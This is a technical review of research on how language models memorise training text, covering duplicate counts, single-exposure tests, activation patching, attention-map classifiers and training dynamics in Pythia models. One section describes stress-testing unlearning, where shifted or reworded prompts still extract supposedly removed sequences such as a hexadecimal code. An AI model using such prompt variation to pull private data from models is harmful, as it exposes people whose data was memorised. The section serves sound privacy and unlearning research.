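They collected 100 sequences of 256 tokens from Wikipedia, BBC News, scientific papers, novels and code in new programming languages. The material appeared online after the Pile's cutoff date, and none of it shared more than 50 consecutive characters with the Pile. They also made a second version of each sequence with its tokens in random order.

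To score a sequence, they prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from the sequence and had the model generate 64 more tokens each time. The memorisation length is the longest run of correct tokens at the start of any continuation. This measure takes the best result from hundreds of prompts, so it is more lenient than the 32-extractable standard, which uses a single prompt.

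### How common memorised text is in the Pile

To choose realistic rates, Huang and colleagues estimated how often memorised text occurs in the deduplicated Pile, the corpus used to train these Pythia models. They tested Pythia 6.9B on a million random sequences of 128 tokens. For about 9,000 of these, the model could reproduce at least 32 tokens after a prompt of 32 or fewer. They took 2,500 of the 9,000, picked 16 tokens from each reproduced passage, and searched for them in about 10 million of the corpus's 98 million training examples.

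Ninety-four per cent of the memorised sequences occurred at least once per 5 million examples, or about 20 times in the full corpus. The median rate corresponds to about 900 copies for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 3,900 for the 160-million-parameter model. Deduplication had evidently left many repeated passages in the Pile.

These estimates can be too high or too low. Documents that do not contain the whole passage may still contain the same 16 tokens, which inflates the count. The search also covered only a tenth of the corpus, so it could not tell one copy from several. A passage with ten copies has nearly a three-in-four chance of appearing at most once in such a sample, which would place it among the remaining 6 per cent. That group therefore cannot be treated as passages that appeared only once in training.

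The researchers examined these 6 per cent, about 150 sequences, and sorted them by hand into four types:

| Type | Share | Why the count is misleading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The prompt usually supplies the variable part of a standard form | Java code that reads a value, followed by code that sets it |
| Variation | 21% | Other copies differ in spacing, punctuation or wording | A psalm with verse numbers |
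| Induction | 17% | The prompt contains a pattern to continue | Table rows in which each number rises by one |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common phrases by a rule visible in the prompt | Enzyme abbreviations, each followed by the full name |

The induction type corresponds to reconstructed sequences, while other sequences with at most five exact copies would count as recollected. The types also differ in how much the model has to store. The model has probably memorised the psalm from copies that exact matching missed, but it can continue a series of rising numbers without having stored it.

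In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment on 1,000 sequences with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The retrained model still completed 74.4 per cent of the sequences, an even higher share than in Liu's experiment, which suggests how much exact matching can miss. The memorised text they had found included many software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in numerous variants. If a model can recite so many passages whose exact count is zero, a count of one is poor evidence that it learned a passage from a single exposure.

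The classification has some gaps. Huang and colleagues write that a checkpoint saved before a sequence appeared in training can already produce it verbatim, but in their appendix they write that it produces the sequence "or a close variant". If it produces only a variant, the model may still have learned the exact wording from the one later exposure. They do not report how many of the 150 sequences they tested on an earlier checkpoint. They also did not classify the frequent memorised sequences, many of which might be templates too.

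### Memorising from a single exposure

To test directly whether one exposure is enough, the researchers continued training Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B from step 80,000 and put a new sequence only in the first batch. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each weight update, so a sequence has less influence in a larger batch. They measured memorisation length every 10 steps for 200 steps, using 16 sequences and their shuffled versions.

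With 128 examples per batch, the larger model's memorisation length peaked at about 12 tokens for ordinary text, and smaller batches increased it. For shuffled text, the length was about 5 tokens in both models at every batch size. The peak came 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimiser's running averages kept applying the effect of that first batch.

Most of the settings favoured memorisation. The learning rate was about twice as high as in pretraining, and the optimiser was fresh. The largest batches contained about 29,000 tokens each, compared with 2.1 million in Pythia's pretraining. Even so, the best run averaged 12 tokens, far fewer than 32. Some of those 12 may also have been predictable without any exposure, and Huang and colleagues give no figure for the control model.

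This is strong evidence that models of up to 6.9 billion parameters do not normally memorise a passage after reading it once. Xu and colleagues likewise could not extract any book excerpt with fewer than 8 copies. But 16 sequences are too few to rule out occasional exceptions, and larger models may need fewer copies. Nguyen's models did memorise some random sequences after seeing them once, but those sequences were 100 random bits long, which is only as much information as about six random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

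A model can still retain some trace of a text it saw only once, even if it can't recite it, as Wei and colleagues found with some test questions. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted conversations once with a rare token attached, and could later distinguish them to some extent from conversations the model had not seen.

### Later checkpoints and shuffled text

Huang and colleagues next tested whether better language models memorise more. They inserted 4 to 10 sequences per run into the training of the 160-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models, starting from checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. They measured memorisation after 40 copies for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one. Later checkpoints memorised longer stretches of text, and the larger model memorised more than the smaller one from half as many copies. Checkpoints of the same size had the same learning rate and optimiser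 state, so these do not explain why later checkpoints memorised more.

But better language ability may be only part of the explanation. At step 1,000, a model is still changing quickly as it learns the basics of language, so it may overwrite new text sooner. Later checkpoints also memorised longer stretches of shuffled text, where grammar helps little. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from a general ability to store sequences, like the meta-memorisation in Nguyen's models.

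With one copy per 50,000 examples, the models memorised the original text better than the shuffled text, except at step 10,000 in the larger model. Huang and colleagues argue that a model does not simply look up a text by a unique identifier, because the unusual combinations in shuffled text would make good identifiers.

However, a model with components dedicated to memorisation could also favour ordinary text over shuffled text, because it can partly predict ordinary text and so has less to store. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it needs 3 bits per token for ordinary text and 12 for shuffled text. It could then store 40 tokens of ordinary text in 120 bits, but only 10 tokens of shuffled text. The result therefore supports a role for language ability in memorisation, but does not show that both use the same components.

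At one copy per 10,000 examples, the gap between original and shuffled text narrowed, especially in the smaller model. The closer spacing of the copies must have caused this if, as it appears, the researchers measured memorisation after the same number of copies at both rates. The result therefore may not show that a model relies less on its language ability when text is heavily repeated, although it resembles Arnold's finding that text complexity matters less when there are many copies.

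Both rates represent heavy duplication. In a corpus with as many examples as the Pile, one copy per 50,000 examples would mean about 2,000 copies, and one per 10,000 would mean almost 10,000. The examples in these runs were only 256 tokens long, compared with 2,048 in pretraining, so the model read an eighth as much other text between copies as it would have at the same rates in pretraining.

### Which memorised tokens depend on the prefix

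The first patching experiment tested whether the prefix determines the whole recitation. Huang and colleagues used 50 inserted sequences, some of them shuffled, that the 160-million-parameter model had trained on. (They give the rate of insertion as one copy per 10 million examples, which is probably a misprint, since they used only about 2 million examples for this training.)

They let the model recite up to a given token, then replaced the residual stream at one prefix position and one layer with the value from a random Pile sequence. They repeated this for all layers and prefix positions, and scored each memorised token:

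dependency = 1 − min over locations of p

Here p is the share of replacements at a location after which the model still produces the token. If replacing a character's name at layer 9 leaves the token intact in 20 per cent of trials, and every other replacement leaves it intact in at least 60 per cent, the dependency is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The published formula has the maximum instead of the minimum, but that would contradict the paper's statement that the first memorised token always scores 1. Patching the last layer at the last prefix token always changes the first memorised token, whereas many other replacements have no effect.

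The share of tokens that depended on the prefix fell as the recitation went on. Many later tokens depended on grammar instead. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening one, and an object depended on its verb. In sequences without clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prefix, particularly its rarer tokens. The dependencies also extended into the middle layers, where values usually represent more than the identity of a token. A check on 50 memorised Pile sequences in Pythia 6.9B gave similar results.

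Huang and colleagues infer that the model may memorise only some of the tokens and fill in the rest with its general language ability. However, a token that does not depend on the prefix may still be memorised, because they patched the prefix but left the tokens the model had already recited in place. If a model had stored a poem as a chain, with each line leading to the next, its later lines would stop depending on the opening but would still come from memory. The experiment can also miss dependencies if several parts of the prefix carry the same information.

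The researchers altered the *Harry Potter* sentence and used the results as evidence that memorised text depends on abstract features. The 6.9-billion-parameter model still recited "perfectly normal, thank you very much" when the family became the Slytherins "of number twenty-one" or the Weasleys "residing at four Privet Drive". It did not do so for the Weasleys "of number four, Privet Drive", so the meaning of the prompt cannot be the only factor. The sentence is also famous, so the Pile may contain parodies and misquotations of it, from which the model could have learned some of this tolerance for changes.

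### Moving internal values between the two models

The second patching experiment tested whether the control model's weights could perform the same function as the treatment model's. Huang and colleagues gave both 160-million-parameter models the same prefix and copied internal values from the treatment model into the control model. Values can be copied between the two models because both started from the same checkpoint and trained on almost identical data.

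The researchers analysed 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised sequences, which had appeared once in every 10,000 examples. The control model, which had never seen the text, predicted about a quarter of these tokens correctly without any help. The researchers attributed these correct predictions to general language ability and excluded those tokens from the test. The other three-quarters or so required something that the model had learned from the inserted copies. The share that the control model can predict may be higher for ordinary text, because some of the sequences were shuffled.

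Copying the residual stream after the last layer into the control model made it produce the next memorised token in 85 per cent of cases, which confirms that the models' internal values are largely interchangeable. But the control model very rarely, if ever, produced four memorised tokens in a row, whichever layer was patched. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the memorised information is distributed across tokens.

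That result does not show that the information is distributed across the weights. The patch covered only the prefix, so the control model processed each new token with its own weights. Even if the treatment model stored the entire passage in ten neurons, those neurons would have to act at every new token, and the control model's neurons would not contain the text. The recitation would still stop after a token or two.

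To compare individual components, the researchers calculated a ratio, R. For an MLP layer, it uses three patches:

- In the "none" patch, the control model receives the treatment model's residual stream from the layer below and its attention output, but the control model's MLP works on its own original input.
- In the "in" patch, the control model's MLP also receives the treatment model's input.
- In the "out" patch, the treatment model's MLP output replaces the control model's.

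If p is the percentage of cases in which each patch produces the next memorised token, then

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

The denominator is the layer's full contribution, and the numerator is the part that the control model's weights can reproduce when they receive the right input. The formula works in the same way for attention. The following examples use invented numbers:

| Layer | p_none | p_in | p_out | R |
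|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 34% | 50% | 24/40 = 60% |
| B | 10% | 22% | 50% | 12/40 = 30% |
| C | 48% | 49% | 50% | 1/2 = 50% |

In layer A, the control model's weights reproduce more than half of the contribution, although that model never trained on the text. In layer B, most of the contribution depends on weights that changed during the treatment model's training. The value of R for layer C means little because the layer hardly affects the result, and an error of one percentage point could move R from 50 per cent to 0 or 100.

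Most attention and MLP layers in the real models had an R above 50 per cent. The exceptions were the MLP in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4 (counting from 0), where R was around 30 per cent. Huang and colleagues think that these components probably store memorised information. But they conclude that the two models share most of their machinery, and that the stored information is difficult to isolate even where R is 30 per cent.

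Either hypothesis would lead us to expect a high R in most layers. The two models differ only by a short period of training on nearly the same data, so most of their weights should have nearly the same effect. The result roughly fits the idea that the model stores new text in a few dedicated components, which would make R low there and high everywhere else. But R is measured over a whole attention or MLP layer, so a low value could come from a few neurons that store the text or from small changes throughout the layer that might also affect other text.

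A more direct test would be to replace the four low-R components in the treatment model with those from the control model. If recitation stopped and performance on other text stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the changes in these layers are specific to the inserted text. Huang and colleagues do not report this test. Their experiment with frozen attention or MLP weights does not locate the text within the MLP layers either. The comparison is also uneven, because MLP layers contain 35 per cent of this model's weights and attention heads only 17 per cent.

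The low-R components fit Stoehr's finding that gradients for memorised paragraphs are concentrated in the lower layers, although the two studies used different models. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) points out an apparent conflict with later work, which found that deactivating attention in the highest layers can reduce recitation while preserving performance. Both findings could be correct, because a low R identifies components that training on the text has changed, whereas deactivation identifies components that recitation needs. An upper layer that has stored none of the text may still be needed to turn the retrieved text into output.

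### Stress tests of unlearning

If memorised text depends on information spread across the prompt, a model may still produce it from a different prompt after unlearning. Huang and colleagues tested this on 90 sequences that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised. For the unlearning, they used gradient ascent (training that raises the loss on the text), Stoehr's fine-tuning of selected weights, and pruning neurons chosen by Hard Concrete.

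For each sequence, they generated about 1,000 altered prompts. Some prompts began later in the original prefix or included up to 20 tokens of the memorised continuation. In others, a similar word replaced one of the original words. The table shows the average number of tokens that matched, out of 50, with the best altered prompt for each sequence:

| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
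|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning of selected weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With the first two methods, the model recited 22 per cent of sequences in full from the original prompt and 56 per cent from altered prompts. In one example, after gradient ascent, the model could not recite a long hexadecimal code from the original prompt, but it recited the code perfectly when the researchers cut a few characters from the start of that prompt. A model cannot guess such a code, so the text must still have been stored in its weights.

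The increase partly reflects the number of attempts, since the researchers compared one original prompt with the best of about 1,000 alternatives. Some shifted prompts also revealed part of the answer, but the reworded prompts did not, and they recovered nearly as much. The best result is still the relevant one for extracting private data, because an attacker can try many prompts.

Neuron pruning withstood the altered prompts better, but the pruned model often responded to them with repetitive text. Pruning lowered token accuracy by 24.8 percentage points on the target sequences and by 9.4 points on the other memorised sequences, so it had substantial side effects without fully removing the targets.

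These failures do not establish that memorised text shares its components with general language ability. A method that changed the wrong weights would fail in the same way even if the text were stored in dedicated components, as existing methods did in *LACUNA*. Gradient ascent and Stoehr's fine-tuning also ran for only ten steps here, so the results may reflect these settings more than what is possible.

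### The limits of a small model and a short training run

The cross-model comparison used only Pythia 160M. This model has little capacity, so it may have to store new text in weights that it also needs for ordinary language. A larger model might have more room for components dedicated to memorised text. The similar results from Pythia 6.9B concern only which tokens depend on the prefix, and do not show whether a control model of that size could perform most of the same computation.

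The treatment model also received all the copies within a short period late in training. In ordinary pretraining, copies of a passage may be spread over the whole run, and the model has to retain the text while learning from billions of other tokens. If this gradually moves repeated text into separate components, or spreads it more widely, these experiments would not detect it.

These experiments also do not show whether the number of copies affects where a model stores a passage. Huang and colleagues inserted text at two rates but report R for only one. Both rates repeat the text heavily, so even comparing them would not have covered text with few copies.

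The paired models that Wei and colleagues trained could be used to extend the comparison to larger models and a wider range of counts. The inserted passages fall between whole documents, and the training data for the two models in each pair otherwise match closely. But the two models were trained separately for the entire run, so their internal values may have diverged too far for patching between them to work.

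## Whether attention patterns differ with the number of copies

Huang, Yang and Potts patched values between their models at only one rate of insertion. Researchers need many memorised sequences with known duplicate counts to find out whether a model processes heavily copied text differently. They can get these from the Pythia models, because the training data and a list of the sequences the models memorised are public. One group of researchers sorted this list into categories, partly by number of copies, and a second group tested whether the models' attention patterns differ between the categories.

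### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided 32-extractable sequences into three categories:

- Recited sequences have more than five copies in the corpus. One example is a Bible verse with 175 copies.
- Reconstructed sequences have at most five copies and continue a repetition or a numerical progression, such as the numbers from 181 to 202.
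- Recollected sequences have at most five copies and no such pattern. One example is a passage about a court's duty to consider a child's wishes, which has two copies.

The duplicate count is for the 32 tokens the model has to produce, not the whole 64-token sequence. The count takes precedence over the pattern, so a number series with six copies is classed as recited text even though it follows a pattern.

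The table shows how many sequences of each kind four of the models memorised. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Model | Recited | Reconstructed | Recollected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 (88.1%) | 30,430 (7.4%) | 18,468 (4.5%) |
| 1B | 878,456 (85.1%) | 49,253 (4.8%) | 105,163 (10.2%) |
| 6.9B | 1,416,014 (84.3%) | 53,968 (3.2%) | 210,314 (12.5%) |
| 12B | 1,566,369 (83.7%) | 55,114 (2.9%) | 249,733 (13.3%) |

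Recited text makes up more than four-fifths of the memorised total in every model. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of recollected sequences grows almost 14-fold, while recited sequences grow about fourfold and reconstructed ones less than twofold. Small models can already continue simple patterns, so extra capacity adds little to reconstruction.

The shares that the paper prints for the largest model, 84.56, 4.10 and 11.34 per cent, do not match its own counts. Prashanth and colleagues report a sudden rise in reconstruction near the end of training and suggest that the model had learned more complex templates, but the share of reconstructed text calculated from the counts fell slightly over that period, from 3.0 to 2.9 per cent.

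### What predicts memorisation in each category

The threshold of five copies is based on how perplexity relates to memorisation in the 12-billion-parameter model. Memorised and non-memorised sequences differ most in perplexity at six copies, while at high counts their perplexities are nearly the same. Perplexity therefore helps predict which rare sequences the model memorised, but not which common ones. Thresholds of one or ten copies gave similar or slightly worse predictions.

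Prashanth and colleagues then trained a logistic regression for each category. Each regression estimates the probability that the model memorised a sequence from a weighted sum of the sequence's features, including duplicate count, token frequency, compressibility and perplexity. Overall, the three regressions predicted memorisation better than a single regression for all text. They also did better than three regressions for categories chosen by an automatic search, except on low-count text without a pattern, where many of the sequences they marked as memorised had not been memorised.

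The features had different weights in each category. Rare tokens made memorisation less likely for text that had few copies and no pattern. An unpredictable prompt made memorisation more likely, except for text that follows a template. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that an unusual prompt often has only one continuation in the corpus and so identifies the passage. A predictable prompt may instead be the start of a common template.

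More copies raised the chance of memorisation below the threshold but had hardly any effect above it. This conflicts with the experiments that assigned duplicate counts at random, in which extraction kept rising well beyond five copies. The regression may have missed a logarithmic effect above the threshold because of how the duplicate counts were scaled. Counts there range from six to tens of thousands, and Prashanth and colleagues rescaled each feature by its standard deviation but do not mention taking logarithms. If the standard deviation were 1,000, for example, going from 6 to 100 copies would change the rescaled feature by less than 0.1.

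The recollected category also contains many Bible passages and legal texts, which probably have more near-duplicates than exact copies. Prashanth and colleagues tested whether near-duplicates explain why the model memorised them. They counted sequences with a similar meaning and a similarly spelled prompt, and found that low-count text with more of these was no more likely to be memorised, and was sometimes less likely. They conjecture that the model memorises the small differences between versions. But near-duplicates could help a model learn a passage while making it harder to reproduce exactly, because the same prompt then has several likely continuations, such as different translations of a verse.

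These results show that memorised sequences have different properties in each category, not that the model uses different components to produce them.

### Training a classifier on attention maps

In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier looked for the categories in the attention weights of Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. For a 64-token sequence, each attention head produces a 64-by-64 grid, in which the number in row i and column j is the weight that token i places on the earlier token j. If the grid is viewed as a greyscale image, a line break that many later tokens attend to appears as a vertical bar, and a repeated phrase appears as a diagonal line because each token attends to its counterpart in the earlier occurrence.

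The researchers therefore used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are common in image recognition. A CNN slides small filters across an image, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. To keep the input small, they merged the grids from all the heads in each layer into one, taking either the maximum or the average at each position. For Pythia 12B, this reduced 1,440 grids to 36.

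Dentan and colleagues trained each CNN to sort sequences into the classes of one taxonomy, using 4,000 examples per class. They kept the training set small and the training short so that a taxonomy would score well only if its classes differed clearly. For each taxonomy, they trained eight CNNs on each of the three models and tested them at three stages of training. With 2,000 test sequences per class, this gave 144,000 predictions for each class.

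They compared 54 taxonomies. All have one class for non-memorised text and divide memorised text into two or three others, using two types of rule. One type sorts sequences by whether they have more than 5, 50 or 1,000 copies. The other is based on how much the first 32 tokens determine the rest. It includes the repetition and number patterns from Prashanth's taxonomy, a rule for source code, and a broader rule called "guess", which covers the same patterns and any sequence whose two halves overlap by at least 0.5 on ROUGE-L or ROUGE-3. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both halves share in the same order, and ROUGE-3 on the runs of three words they share.

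### How the taxonomies scored

Dentan and colleagues measured the CNNs' performance on each class with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of sequences the CNN assigns to a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of sequences in the class that the CNN finds. They ranked each taxonomy by its lowest class F1 score, so that one poorly recognised class would lower the taxonomy's rank.

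Prashanth's taxonomy scored 64.7 per cent. The table shows how the CNNs classified sequences from each of its four classes, as percentages of the true class. The F1 scores can be calculated from the published error counts.

| True class | Assigned non-memorised | Assigned recited | Assigned reconstructed | Assigned recollected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-memorised | 84.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 87.5 |
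| Recited | 1.9 | 76.9 | 4.3 | 16.9 | 81.6 |
| Reconstructed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90.0 | 9.7 | 84.6 |
| Recollected | 6.2 | 9.5 | 17.6 | 66.7 | 64.7 |

The best four-class taxonomy scored 72.8 per cent. It separates non-memorised text, memorised text with at most 50 copies, source code with more than 50 copies, and everything else. A three-class taxonomy scored highest overall, at 89.0 per cent, and also ranked first in each of the three Pythia models. Its classes are non-memorised text, guessed text (memorised sequences that meet the guess rule) and recalled text (all other memorised sequences).

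Random guessing gives an F1 score of 25 per cent with four balanced classes and 33.3 per cent with three. The researchers adjusted for this by rescaling the scores so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

normalised F1 = (F1 − chance) / (100 − chance)

The best four-class taxonomy then scores (72.8 − 25) / 75 = 63.7 per cent, and the three-class taxonomy scores (89.0 − 33.3) / 66.7 = 83.5 per cent (the paper gives 83.6). Prashanth's taxonomy scores 52.9 per cent.

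This adjustment removes only the advantage in random guessing. The lowest of four scores still tends to be lower than the lowest of three, and dividing a class further gives the CNN more ways to be wrong, even if the new division reflects a real difference. Mutual information, which measures how much the predicted class reduces uncertainty about the true one, does not have this problem. Based on the published error counts, it is about 1.07 bits for Prashanth's taxonomy and 1.02 bits for the three-class one. So although the CNNs made more errors with Prashanth's taxonomy, their predictions distinguished the sequences slightly better.

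The guess class also has an advantage because it is defined by overlap between the two halves of the text. An attention head that follows repetition shows this overlap as a diagonal line in the grid, whether or not the model has memorised the text, so the CNN may only be recognising repetition. Testing a classifier on grids that mark only which tokens are identical would show how much of the 89.0 per cent depends on the model's attention.

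"Guess" is also a misleading name for some of these sequences. One example is a list of software packages in which each line repeats a long file path and changes only the last part, from "coordination" to "core". The overlap explains how the model can predict the path, but not how it predicts which package comes next. Dentan and colleagues did not test whether a model that had never trained on such sequences could complete them.

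### Whether the number of copies leaves a trace

Dentan and colleagues conclude that duplication makes memorisation more likely but does not change the mechanism. They note that the two best taxonomies do not use the number of copies, and that the CNNs often misclassified recollected text. They also write that attention does not differ meaningfully between a random planted sequence and a software licence with 50 or 1,000 copies. However, their samples came from the Pile, and they did not test planted sequences as a class.

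The first argument is weak because of how the taxonomies were built. Every four-class taxonomy uses the number of copies, as do all but three of the 27 three-class taxonomies. Two of those three rank first and second, but the third, which separates code from other text, ranks 13th among the three-class taxonomies, behind some based only on the number of copies.

The full results in the supplement include taxonomies that divide memorised text by a single rule. The third column of the table uses the researchers' own baseline for chance. The fourth uses a baseline of 50, which is the score each memorised class would get if a CNN recognised non-memorised text perfectly but divided memorised text at random.

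| Division of memorised text | Lowest F1 | Normalised, baseline 33.3 | Normalised, baseline 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess rule or not | 89.0 | 83.5 | 78.0 |
| Repetition or number pattern, or not | 87.7 | 81.6 | 75.4 |
| More than 5 copies or not | 80.8 | 71.2 | 61.6 |
| More than 50 copies or not | 76.5 | 64.8 | 53.0 |
| Source code or not | 75.6 | 63.4 | 51.2 |
| More than 1,000 copies or not | 69.4 | 54.1 | 38.8 |

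All three divisions by number of copies score well above both baselines, and the differences are too large to come from random variation between runs, so the attention maps contain information about the number of copies. The supplement lists each of these divisions twice, once named after the common text and once after the rare text, and the two scores always differ by less than 1 point.

Even within Prashanth's taxonomy, the CNNs recognised recited text fairly well, with an F1 score of 81.6 per cent, compared with 64.7 per cent for recollected text. Among the recited and recollected sequences that the CNNs placed in one of these two classes, they classified 82 per cent of the recited and 88 per cent of the recollected sequences correctly. Dentan and colleagues say that attention to many recited sequences resembled attention to reconstructed ones, but the CNNs classified only 4.3 per cent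 of recited sequences as reconstructed.

Guessable text might explain this difference if it is more common among sequences with few copies. One of the four-class taxonomies sets guessed text aside and then divides the remaining memorised text at five copies. Its lowest F1 score is 69.1 per cent. With thresholds of 50 and 1,000 copies, the lowest scores are 64.5 and 61.5 per cent. If attention patterns did not differ with the number of copies and the CNNs otherwise did as well as with the three-class taxonomy, the two groups of recalled text would each score about 46 per cent. This estimate is rough because the mix of sequences is different, but the comparison suggests that guessable text does not fully explain the difference.

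The trace still does not prove a separate mechanism, because the CNN could be recognising the kind of text. Licences, web page code and legal notices have more copies than other text, and they also have a distinctive layout and vocabulary. Researchers could test this explanation by training the same CNN on non-memorised sequences with few and many copies. If it separated these just as well, the attention pattern would be unrelated to recitation.

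The results for recollected text have a different problem. Exact matching misses near-duplicates, so the class includes passages that appeared many times in the training data in slightly different versions. If the attention patterns for these passages resemble those for recited text, the CNNs will appear to misclassify them even when they identify the pattern correctly. This fits the researchers' view that memorisation from a few exposures is often an illusion, as Huang and colleagues also found. But it also makes the low score for recollected text poor evidence that attention patterns are the same for truly rare and common text.

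The scores fall as the threshold rises, which fits the claim that 50 and 1,000 copies have similar effects. If a distinct pattern appeared only above 1,000 copies, that threshold should divide the data most clearly. However, each taxonomy allows only one threshold, so the group with at most 1,000 copies includes everything from single copies to hundreds. None of the 54 taxonomies compares, for example, 6 to 50 copies with more than 1,000, which would directly test whether extreme duplication changes how a model attends to text.

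### Lower layers for guessed text, last layers for recalled text

Dentan and colleagues also examined which parts of the attention maps the CNNs used to tell the three classes apart. For each sequence, they used guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at every layer of the CNN, to find the attention weights that could raise the score of a class. They then subtracted the average result for the other classes:

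C = B(true class) − average of B(other two classes)

B is the grid that guided backpropagation produces for a class. They removed the negative values of C, rescaled the rest and multiplied them by the attention weights, so that only positions the model attended to would count. They then took the maximum over the heads in each layer and averaged over sequences and CNNs.

In Pythia 12B, which the researchers describe as having 36 layers, the result for guessed text peaked at layer 6. The grid for that layer has diagonal lines in the half where tokens attend to the 32-token prompt, and the grids for layers 7 to 9 are similar. They attribute this to simple links between the prompt and the continuation, such as repetition, which early layers can detect.

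For recalled text, the result was highest in the last layer, just below the diagonal of the grid, where each token attends to the few tokens before it. Layers 31 to 35 showed a similar pattern. Dentan and colleagues link this to Huang's finding that many memorised tokens do not depend on the prompt. They propose that the model stores some tokens of a passage and uses short-range attention in its last layers to fill in the rest.

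The middle layers mattered most for non-memorised text. The researchers infer that attention in these layers is important for general ability but contributes little to recalled text. Their method cannot show this, because the subtraction removes whatever the classes have in common and leaves only their differences. If a middle layer did the same essential work for recalled and non-memorised text, that work would not appear in either result.

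The results also explain the CNN's decisions, not the language model's. A pattern in the last layer could help the CNN recognise recalled text even if the language model does not need it to recite the text. For example, attention may look different when the model is nearly certain of each next token, regardless of where the text is stored.

### Reconciling earlier findings by type of text

Stoehr and colleagues found that gradients for memorised paragraphs were concentrated in the lower layers of GPT-Neo 125M, where they also found their memorisation head. Other researchers reduced recitation by bypassing attention in the last layers. *Guess or Recall?* attributes the difference between these findings to the type of text. Dentan and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the samples in Stoehr's dataset were code. They argue that lower layers can follow code's regular syntax, so Stoehr's finding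 mainly describes guessed text, while the last layers matter for recalled text.

If this explanation were right, it would matter for the question of duplication, because studies could disagree about where memorised text is stored simply by using different mixtures of text. But the figure of 54 per cent does not establish it. Code is not necessarily guessed text, and Dentan and colleagues do not report how many of Stoehr's paragraphs meet their guess rule. Stoehr and colleagues had already removed paragraphs in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct, which would have excluded much of the most repetitive text. They also obtained their result by comparing memorised paragraphs with controls. If the controls contain about as much code, code alone cannot explain the difference, and Dentan and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two groups.

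Guessed text cannot account for all the evidence that lower layers are important. Huang's experiments also pointed to lower layers, even though the inserted sequences were mostly ordinary prose or shuffled text and the analysis excluded tokens that the control model could already predict. The findings may differ because some methods identify the weights that training changed, while others identify the layers needed to recite the text.

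A direct test would split Stoehr's 442 memorised paragraphs by whether they meet the guess rule and calculate the gradients for each group. If the concentration in the lower layers disappeared for the paragraphs that do not meet the rule, the type of text would be a good explanation.

### What pooled attention maps can miss

Merging the heads in each layer makes it hard to detect a change in a single head. Pythia 12B has 40 heads per layer, so if one head increased its attention to a token by 0.4, the average would rise by only 0.01. The maximum would not change if another head already attended more strongly to that token. The CNNs can therefore find broad differences between layers, but they could easily miss a head that works only on heavily copied text.

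The classifier also leaves out the MLP layers. In the experiments with random sequences, attention mostly identified the sequence, while the MLP stored at least part of it. If this also holds for language models, text with 10 copies and text with 10,000 could produce similar attention maps even if the model stored them in different MLP neurons. Texts stored in the same neurons could also produce different attention maps.

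Dentan and colleagues ablated nothing, and they acknowledge that their evidence about location is indirect. They also used only Pythia models. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* is a starting point for a more direct test, since it prunes heads in two of the same three model sizes. For each Pythia model, it samples 20,000 sequences from the public list of memorised text and counts how many the model reproduces before and after pruning. Sorting these sequences by duplicate count, and separately by the guess rule, would show whether rare and heavily copied text depend on the same heads.

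## Tracing which training updates build and erase a memory

The studies of Pythia's attention maps examined finished models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* follows memorised sequences through Pythia's training to find which weight changes build a memory and which erase it. The researchers conclude that a model needs many copies to memorise heavily duplicated text because other training text keeps overwriting it, whereas other text seldom overwrites the rare sequences that a model memorises.

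### Four groups of sequences

The researchers studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and sampled four groups of 32 sequences for each model. They took the memorised sequences from the public list in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023). That list covers only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence.

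| | More than five copies | At most five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Recited | Recollected |
| Not memorised | Duplicated control | Control |

Comparing only memorised and non-memorised text would mix the effects of copying and memorisation. With four groups, a property of much-copied text in general should appear in both groups on the left, and a property of memorised text should appear in both groups at the top.

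The separation is incomplete, because "more than five" covers everything from six copies to tens of thousands. The researchers did not match the counts within this range, so the recited sequences probably have many more copies than the duplicated controls. They used Prashanth's counts of exact copies in the deduplicated Pile. (Their appendix gives the duplicated controls at most five copies, but this contradicts the main text and must be a misprint.)

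The number of copies in the corpus can also differ from the number of times a model saw a sequence, because a model can train on the same copy more than once. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pythia* that these models went through the deduplicated corpus about one and a half times, so a model may have read a sequence with five copies up to ten times.

### From a change in loss to three factors

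The method comes from *ExPLAIND*, by Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025). It starts with a single training step, which changes the weights from θₛ to θₛ₊₁. For a small step, the change in the loss on a sequence x is approximately the gradient of that loss multiplied by the change in the weights. The gradient can itself change during the step, so the method averages it over 100 points between the old and new weights. If Φ is this average, then

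loss(θₛ₊₁; x) − loss(θₛ; x) = Φ · (θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two values for each weight and adds the results. The equation is exact if the average covers every point on the line.

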